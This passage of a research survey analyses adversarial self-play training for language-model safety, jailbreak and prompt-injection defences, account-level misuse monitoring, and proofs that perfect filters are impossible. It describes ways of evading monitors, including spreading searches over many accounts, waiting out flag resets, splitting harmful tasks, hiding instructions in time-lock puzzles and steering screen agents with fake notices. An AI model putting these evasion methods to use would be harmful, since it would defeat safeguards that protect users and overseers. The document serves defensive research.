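The card also describes jailbreak tests with attackers that were not used in training. These attackers supplied half the prompts in each fixed test. In an adaptive test, other held-out attackers, which OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training, changed their approach over several turns, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test. These tests are more convincing than tests against attackers the model trained against, though OpenAI still chose the attackers. They also measure only the model, because OpenAI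 switched off the classifiers that normally protect it.

Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of adversarial training with reinforcement learning, and list a 2025 Google paper on defending Gemini among earlier studies of automated attackers. They say such training usually used attacks from people, from models following written instructions or from real incidents. Earlier automated attackers either had no special training or trained on narrow goals in a few settings. GPT-Red differs mainly in scale and variety.

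### The equilibrium argument

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, offer a theoretical reason to expect self-play to produce safe models. In their system, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender, and each role keeps its reasoning hidden from the other. The theory treats this as a game in which a judge gives each reply a score r between −1 and 1. Harmful replies score below zero, and a plain refusal scores exactly zero. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it:

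min over attackers, max over defenders, of the average of r(prompt, reply).

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt scores at least zero, which means that the judge considers it safe. The defender can always get zero by refusing, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt did produce a reply with a negative score, the attacker could gain by sending that prompt every time, which would make the average negative, so the pair of strategies was not at equilibrium.

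This describes the end point but doesn't show that training reaches it. Each training step makes a player better against the opponent it has just faced, so the players can keep cycling through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always switch to whatever beats the other's last move never settle on a strategy, even though the game has an equilibrium in which both choose at random. A defender could similarly lose its resistance to old attacks while it learns to resist new ones.

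The proof also assumes an attacker that would exploit any prompt that produces a bad reply. A real attacker tries a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so training can appear to converge simply because the attacker has stopped finding new attacks. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge, which makes mistakes.

Even a true equilibrium might be useless, because a defender that refuses everything is at equilibrium if the attacker sends only requests for which no reply scores better than a refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore have the attacker also disguise harmless requests as harmful ones, and it wins if the defender refuses them. This and other added rewards make the actual training differ from the game in the proof. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

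There is some evidence that training makes lasting progress rather than only cycling through the same strategies. When Wallace and colleagues matched attackers from different stages of one run against defenders from different stages, later attackers nearly always did better than earlier ones against every defender, old or new. If training had only cycled, later attackers would have lost some of their ability to beat old defenders.

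Self-RedTeam also worked in experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its attacks were 17.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. It cut attack success by up to 95% across 14 benchmarks for models that had already had safety training. Some attacks still worked even in the best case, so the models had not reached the end point in the proof. Training on the game alone could make a model worse at open-ended conversation, and Liu and colleagues countered this by mixing in ordinary examples.

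### Four academic systems

Four systems from 2026 improve attacks and defences together in different ways. CoER trains both sides with reinforcement learning and keeps earlier versions of each as extra opponents, so that the defender doesn't forget old attacks. CoDeL trains only the defender. Its attacker is a search program that uses another language model to write injections and favours the ones the defender is slow to notice.

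*Peer Pressure*, by Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) at Amazon, trains four attackers and four defenders and periodically replaces the weakest with altered copies or combinations of stronger ones. The researchers used this method for a jailbreak filter and for a code reviewer that looks for hidden security flaws.

*Evolution Under Fire* changes the program around the model without changing the model's weights. This program controls what the model reads, which tools it can use and how its actions are checked. GPT-5 studies records of earlier failures and writes a new version of the program. A version can be developed further only if it keeps at least 80% of the original's successes on each measure of usefulness. In a separate stage, GPT-5 writes new attacks, and the search keeps those that succeed without stopping the model from completing the user's task.

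| System | Attack success, before and after | Usefulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CoER | 41.3% → 0.2% | Tasks completed without attack: 77.9% → 80.5% |
| CoDeL | 36.4% → 4.2% | Tasks completed without attack: 63.2% → 77.9% |
| *Peer Pressure*, jailbreak filter | 36.0% → 4.6% | Safe prompts refused: 2.1% → 3.8% |
| *Evolution Under Fire*, AgentDyn | 50.4% → 3.0% | Tasks completed without attack: 45.0% → 46.7% |
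| *Evolution Under Fire*, Agent-SafetyBench | 82.6% → 62.0% | Helpfulness score: 54.8% → 48.3% |

The rows are not comparable, because the models, attacks and tasks all differ. Most of the systems kept or improved the model's usefulness. The clearest loss was on Agent-SafetyBench, where the defence also helped least. That benchmark covers a wider range of unsafe behaviour than prompt injection. On AgentDyn, another measure of usefulness fell from 28 successes in 28 cases to 25.

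CoER's result depends heavily on a step after the co-evolution. Training the attacker and defender against each other cut attack success from 41.3% to 25.8%. Zhang and colleagues then had two stronger models do the same kinds of task under attack and trained the defender to copy their safe solutions, which cut the rate to 0.2%. Co-evolution still contributed. When the defender skipped it and only copied, attack success was 15.0% if the stronger models had faced fixed attacks and 6.0% if they had faced CoER's trained attackers. The copying step requires a stronger model, which a company training the world's best model doesn't have.

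CoDeL shows why the attacker should keep changing. A defender trained against a fixed set of attacks cut their success rate from 40% to under 5% in three rounds and then had little left to learn. In the final test, it let through 9.7% of attacks, more than twice as many as a defender trained against a changing attacker. When Yang and colleagues instead froze the defender, the attacker's success rate rose from 27% to 66%.

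Pahwa and colleagues found something similar with their code reviewer. The attacker had to hide a known type of flaw in a working change to a program, and software ran a real exploit to confirm the flaw. On four applications that the reviewer had never seen, it scored 64.8% in a test where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training on security examples gave 59.3%, and training against a frozen attacker gave 60.8%. Even on the application it had trained on, the reviewer caught 84% of flawed changes but also flagged 10% of sound ones. If 1% of all changes were flawed, only about 8% of its warnings would be correct.

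*Evolution Under Fire* makes a weaker case for adaptive attacks. Wang and colleagues ran two searches from the same starting point, each with 128 further attempts at a new design, and gave only one search the newly written attacks. Among designs at least as useful as the one they chose, the lowest attack success rate was 3.0% with the new attacks and 26.1% without. However, the chosen design came from the search with the new attacks, so that search was certain to contain a design that was useful enough. A fairer comparison is the number of acceptable designs with attack success below about 6%, which was four with the new attacks and one without. A third search used attacks generated by simple rules and also reached 3.0%, but with a less useful design.

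The finished program also protected a different model without further search, cutting attack success from 32.1% to 0.9%. A company can replace such a program without retraining its model, which could shorten repairs. But Wang and colleagues completed only one round of feedback from new attacks, so their results do not show whether the gains would continue over many rounds.

### Whether defenders overfit to their own attacker

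The main objection to this training is that a defender may learn one attacker's habits and remain weak against others. If the company then measures progress with the same attacker, it won't notice the weakness.

In CoER, Zhang and colleagues also tested their defender against GPT-5.4, which had played no part in the training and adapted its attacks during each task.

| Stage of training | Success of CoER's own attacker | Success of GPT-5.4 |
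|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| After co-evolution | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| After copying stronger models | 0.2% | 14.1% |

The gains from co-evolution carried over well to the outside attacker, GPT-5.4, but the gains from the last step mostly did not. That step almost eliminated the success of CoER's own attacker but barely affected GPT-5.4's. The stronger models had produced their safe solutions while facing attackers from the same training run, so the defender may have learned to handle those attackers in particular. The two columns come from different benchmarks, which could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

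Zhang and colleagues also trained an attacker further against the finished defender, and it never succeeded on more than 0.6% of the cases that counted. But this attacker started from one that had already trained with the defender, so it may have missed the same weaknesses. When four of the saved attackers made two attempts each at every case, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases. The researchers note that their attacker and defender started from the same base model, and that a different kind of attacker might expose weaknesses theirs missed.

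CoDeL did better in a similar check. In the last round of training, its own attacker succeeded 3.2% of the time. Yang and colleagues then tested the defender on AutoDojo and ASPI, two sets of attacks that other researchers had designed to adapt to the defence under test. The attacks succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, well above 3.2%, but Meta-SecAlign, the strongest rival defence, let through 18.9% and 17.5%.

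A defender can also overfit to its training setting. On the application used in training, the code reviewer from *Peer Pressure* scored 13 percentage points higher than one with ordinary security training, but its lead was 5.5 points on unfamiliar applications.

Independent testers at the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of their tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had resisted GPT-Red's prompt injections well. GPT-Red's training explains this better than its style of attack does, because it had practised jailbreaks less than prompt injection. The institute's testers were also attacking the whole system, including its classifiers. Four outside organisations later tested GPT-6 Astra and found no qualifying jailbreak.

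The objection is therefore partly right. Defenders do learn to resist attackers they weren't trained against, but in CoER and CoDeL the outside attackers succeeded much more often than the in-house ones. A company that measures success rates only with its own attacker probably overestimates its defence.

### Unequal budgets

None of these studies tests an independent attacker against a defender with equal computing power. Self-RedTeam comes closest, but one model plays both roles in turn, so whatever it learns in one role carries over to the other. Pahwa and colleagues gave equal budgets to the training methods they compared, and Wang and colleagues gave equal budgets to searches with and without new attacks. These comparisons help to show which way of building a defence works best, but not whether the attacker or the defender would win if both had the same budget.

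Researchers could test whether self-play favours the attacker or the defender as computation grows. They could freeze a trained defender, give an outside attacker as much computation as the defender's training used, then increase both amounts together and measure whether a successful attack takes more or less computation. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, equal growth in both sides' resources helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The published experiments don't show whether self-play follows the same pattern, or which stage it has reached.

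## What each side can see and do that the other cannot

Even if attackers and defenders had the same AI model and budget, an attacker would usually need only one working attack, while a defender would have to find and close many weaknesses. To find them all first, the defender would have to search much faster than the attackers.

An attacker can also tolerate far more failures than a filter can. A failed query in the AI Security Institute's automated search cost about 0.05 cents, so a method that fails 9,999 times in 10,000 would still cost only about $5 per success. A filter has to keep its false alarms much rarer, because each one blocks somebody's legitimate request. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, therefore judge monitors by how much misuse they catch at a fixed false-alarm rate.

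Attackers can also keep their discoveries secret. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that some people hoard new jailbreaks so they can use them before AI companies close the loopholes. This delays the repair, but an attacker who uses a jailbreak heavily or sells it is more likely to expose it.

Companies that run models on their own servers have different advantages. They can build safeguards that use the values a model computes internally, as Anthropic has done, while customers see only the replies. They can practise on private copies, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Their fixes reach every user at once because nobody has to install a patch. They can also withdraw a model and later restore it worldwide, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026).

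### Account-level monitoring

The company also sees all its users' traffic, so it can look for attack patterns across many requests. Searching for a jailbreak is easier to notice this way than using a finished one, because failed attempts trigger the classifier. The AI Security Institute recommends such monitoring in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* because improving a classifier that judges each exchange alone may do little to stop an automated search.

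Suppose a search takes 660,000 queries, as the institute's did against Anthropic's classifiers, and the classifier flags half of them. (The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, and the flagged share here is invented.) The search produces 330,000 flags. If the company bans an account at its 20th flag, an account lasts 40 queries on average and the search uses up 16,500 accounts. In general, if a search takes N queries, the classifier flags a share f of them, the company bans an account after T flags and each account costs a, the attacker pays

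a × N × f/T

for accounts. The table assumes a price of $2 each.

| Share of queries flagged | Flags before a ban | Accounts used | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 3,300 | $6,600 |
| 50% | 20 | 16,500 | $33,000 |
| 50% | 5 | 66,000 | $132,000 |
| 10% | 20 | 3,300 | $6,600 |

An attacker can keep searching by spreading requests over many accounts, but this makes the search much more expensive. With a threshold of 20 flags, the accounts cost 100 times the $330 the institute paid to run its queries. The attacker can reduce the cost by finding a search method that triggers fewer flags.

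If the flag count resets each month, a patient attacker can also stop using each account at 19 flags and wait for the reset. The search would take about 17 months with 1,000 accounts and less than one month with 20,000.

Networks of that size exist. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and training their own models on the replies. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. These accounts probably triggered far fewer flags than a jailbreak search would, because most of the individual requests looked harmless.

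Anthropic linked the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and repetitive prompts. Such links can greatly raise an attacker's costs, because if each ban also exposes nine unused accounts from the same buyer, the attacker may need ten times as many accounts. But detection can be slow. MiniMax's campaign reached more than 13 million exchanges, even though Anthropic noticed it while it was still running.

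Attackers can avoid triggering a flag by splitting a forbidden task into questions that each look harmless. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) studied defences that try to catch this by keeping a record of each user's earlier requests. They call these defences promising but conclude that attackers still have a considerable advantage.

### Catching misuse in time

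A monitor that reads a whole conversation can still flag an attack too late. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, the user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, and in others an outsider had planted instructions in material the agent read. They tested 17 monitor set-ups, counting a flag as timely only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. This window was typically 10 messages for split tasks and 2 for planted instructions. Once it closes, the damage may be permanent, because stolen data cannot be recalled.

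Monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones, scoring 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on planted instructions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on planted instructions. The test's design partly explains this low score, because the harmless transcripts also contained planted instructions, but the agent refused them.

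All the monitors were poor at flagging split tasks at the right time. Pramod and colleagues also allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, far more than a popular service could accept, so a real monitor would have to catch misuse while raising fewer false alarms.

### Wrongly banned users

Banning accounts after fewer flags stops attackers sooner but bans more innocent people. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests and a busy user sends 1,000 a month. If the false alarms are independent, a ban after three flags in a month would remove about 1.4% of such users each month, and a ban after five would remove about 0.02%. But some kinds of legitimate work trigger far more false alarms than others. A security engineer who sends the same number of requests with a false-alarm rate of 2% would average 20 flags a month, and even a ban after 20 flags would give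 them about a 50% chance of losing the account each month.

Companies publish little about false bans, but there are some figures on appeals. Anthropic (2025) reported that it banned 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans. In the next six months, it overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals. For January to June 2026, its Transparency Hub reports 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans (Anthropic, 2026). The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% in 2025 to about 11% in the first half of 2026.

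The rate of wrongful bans is uncertain. The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.4% of bans in early 2026, but many wrongly banned people may not appeal. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the rate would be 11%. That is probably too high, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. The figures also cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't show how accurately Anthropic identifies people searching for jailbreaks.

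### Models that anyone can download

Account-level monitoring works only while the developer controls access to the model. Once the developer releases the weights, anyone can run a private copy. An attacker can then search for attacks offline with white-box access, and the developer sees no flagged requests and has no account to ban. The developer can publish a safer version, but can't recall or patch the old copies. In the simple model of the race, those copies are never repaired, so the share of time they are exposed approaches 100%, however long the first breach took.

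It has also become easier to remove an open model's refusals altogether, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary. The Indian Express reports that a method called Heretic does this with very little effort. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the newspaper that the task had been very complicated a year earlier and that people could now do it from a phone.

Open models might also help attackers find jailbreaks for closed ones, but few studies from 2025 and 2026 test this directly. The closest evidence comes from replay tests by Jain and colleagues and by Gautam and colleagues, mostly on commercial models. Most attacks in these tests failed on models other than their original targets. Methods seem to carry over better than individual prompts, as Mao and colleagues found with their agent's explanations of why attacks work.

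Some defences rely on the fact that altered images that fool one model often fail on another. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, expected this to help a safeguard in which a second model checks what the first reports seeing on a screen. When they tested it, an image attack aimed at the first model still got past the check, because it made that model's false report look plausible to the second.

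Even poor transfer could help an attacker avoid many flagged requests. Suppose 3% of the attacks found on an open model also work on a closed one, each independently of the others. An attacker who tries 100 of them has a 95% chance that at least one works. If the closed system flags every failure and bans an account after 20 flags, those 100 attempts use up about five accounts, compared with 16,500 accounts for the full search in the earlier example. The real chance of success would probably be lower, because attacks found in the same way tend to fail together. The transfer tests also mostly measured whether a model refuses, and an attacker may still have to get past a separate classifier.

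### What the impossibility proofs show

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) use three arguments to try to prove that filters that judge text by its meaning can't work, however good the defender's data or computing power.

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, the long history of malware detection shows that the problem is hard in practice.

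Their second argument applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can recode its output by any reversible rule the user supplies, that the filter has no access to the rule, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden if the user can decode it. For any harmless text and any forbidden one, some rule turns the forbidden text into the harmless one. The user may know that rule, so the filter has to block the harmless text too. The filter must therefore block either everything or nothing.

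This sets a very strict standard. If a user's rule says that the word "yes" stands for a complete recipe, the user must already have the recipe, so they learn nothing when the model replies "yes". Real attackers need a rule that works on text they haven't seen, and models make mistakes when they apply complicated rules. The proof also covers only filters that judge the output alone. A classifier that reads each reply together with its request, as Anthropic's does, may notice the instruction to use a code.

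The third argument is that a user can collect harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something forbidden. This can defeat even a filter that judges every exchange correctly. But the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to put them together, which many would-be attackers don't.

The main proof in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool. These puzzles are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. An attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle and hides it in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve it or tell the prompt from an innocent one.

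The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide a message in, and that the filter is much faster than the model. The last assumption is realistic, because companies want filters that are cheap to run. The model in the proof is much less realistic, because Ball and colleagues construct it to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and obey the contents. They acknowledge that it is contrived, but point out that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract in 2016.

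They also prove a result about output filters that holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. For any model, there is a second model and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. The proof constructs both the second model and the definition, so the result doesn't show that a company would face this problem when filtering, say, instructions for making a known poison.

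Both papers show that a perfect filter is impossible under their assumptions. Neither estimates how many queries, hours or dollars it takes to break a particular filter on a particular model. Two breakable filters can still differ greatly in how much work an attacker needs, as Boundary Point Jailbreaking showed. The proofs by Ball and colleagues don't cover safeguards that use the model's internal activations, such as the first check in Anthropic's newest system.

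### Limiting what a successful attack can do

Glukhov and colleagues recommend that companies treat the problem as one of computer security and use access controls and user monitoring. An agent without permission to send money can't be tricked into sending it, even by a new attack. But useful agents need some permissions, and an attacker can misuse those.

Developers can also separate the user's instructions from outside material. Willison (2026) describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models can't reliably distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input. Some designs therefore enforce the separation in ordinary software instead of relying on the model.

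CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two language models. The first turns the user's request into a complete plan, written as a short program, before the system opens any email or web page. The second extracts facts, such as a date or an address, from this outside material but can't change the plan. Software runs the program and, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains, checks each tool call against rules about where the data came from. If a planted email tells the agent to forward the user's files, the agent doesn't forward them, because the plan contains no such step.

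*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences against an automated attacker that rewrote each injection over six rounds, using only its success rate as feedback. The table shows results on the banking, workplace chat and travel tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. It includes Progent, which limits an agent's tool use to what a policy derived from the user's request allows. Programs judged each attack by its effects, such as whether money had moved (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026), so the results don't depend on an AI judge.

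| Agent's model | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: Progent | Attack success: CaMeL | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: Progent | Tasks completed: CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 52.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% |
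| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, and its few failures were all in travel tasks. But agents using it completed between a third and three-fifths fewer tasks even when they weren't under attack. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted most attacks anyway, CaMeL prevented about one successful attack in every 75 attempts and reduced usefulness by 30 percentage points. The case for using CaMeL with that model depends on whether stronger attackers would do much better against the unprotected model, since better wording should help them little against CaMeL.

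Progent was almost as secure on several models and reduced task completion much less. But on AgentDyn, where the tasks are more open-ended, agents using Progent with GPT-4o mini completed only 6.7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence. A newer design called ROPE allows a sensitive action only if its details trace back to the user. Agents using it completed 43.3% of the AgentDyn tasks, and attack success fell from 59.1% to 2.9%. ROPE and AutoDojo share some designers, so an independent test would be useful.

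The user's wording also affects whether an attack succeeds. When users told an agent to follow whatever instructions it found in a document, attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded about half the time against three filters. In such cases, injected text can look like ordinary data, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands may miss it. CaMeL, by contrast, can't easily carry out a legitimate task whose steps appear only in an outside document.

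### Agents that operate a screen

Planning ahead is harder when an agent has to click through programs and websites, because it doesn't know what will appear. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for such agents by having the planning model write branches for likely situations, such as a cookie notice. They report that the design retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance, based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The protected agent completed 62 of them with five attempts at each, but only 31 (28%) with one.

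They also showed that an attacker who can't add a step to the plan can still supply false information that sends the agent down a branch already in it. In their tests, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to a malicious website. CaMeL's original rules about data can block some such attacks, but they are hard to apply to a click, because its meaning depends on what is on the screen.

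CaMeL also treats the user as trusted, so it does not protect against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, or against a user who splits a harmful request into innocent-looking steps.

### Confirmation and restricted access

Asking a person to approve consequential actions can stop an attack that no filter recognised. It works poorly when the requests are frequent, as Anthropic found with Claude Code's permission prompts. A complete plan is easier to approve because the user can inspect it once, before the agent acts. But false information can still lead the agent to take the wrong branch of the plan later.

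Companies can also restrict who uses their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to a few organisations because it was so good at finding software flaws, and OpenAI announced a similar restriction for its own technology, according to The Indian Express. An attacker then has to get into an approved organisation before searching for a jailbreak.

Checking users' identities also helps when the same request could be legitimate or criminal. The security company LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing the network's defences. LayerX reported the loophole, but it was still open weeks later. Closing it might have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own networks, and a filter that reads only the request can't determine whether the user has permission. An AI company that verifies its customers can check for permission,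 but legitimate defenders outside the approved group lose access to the model.
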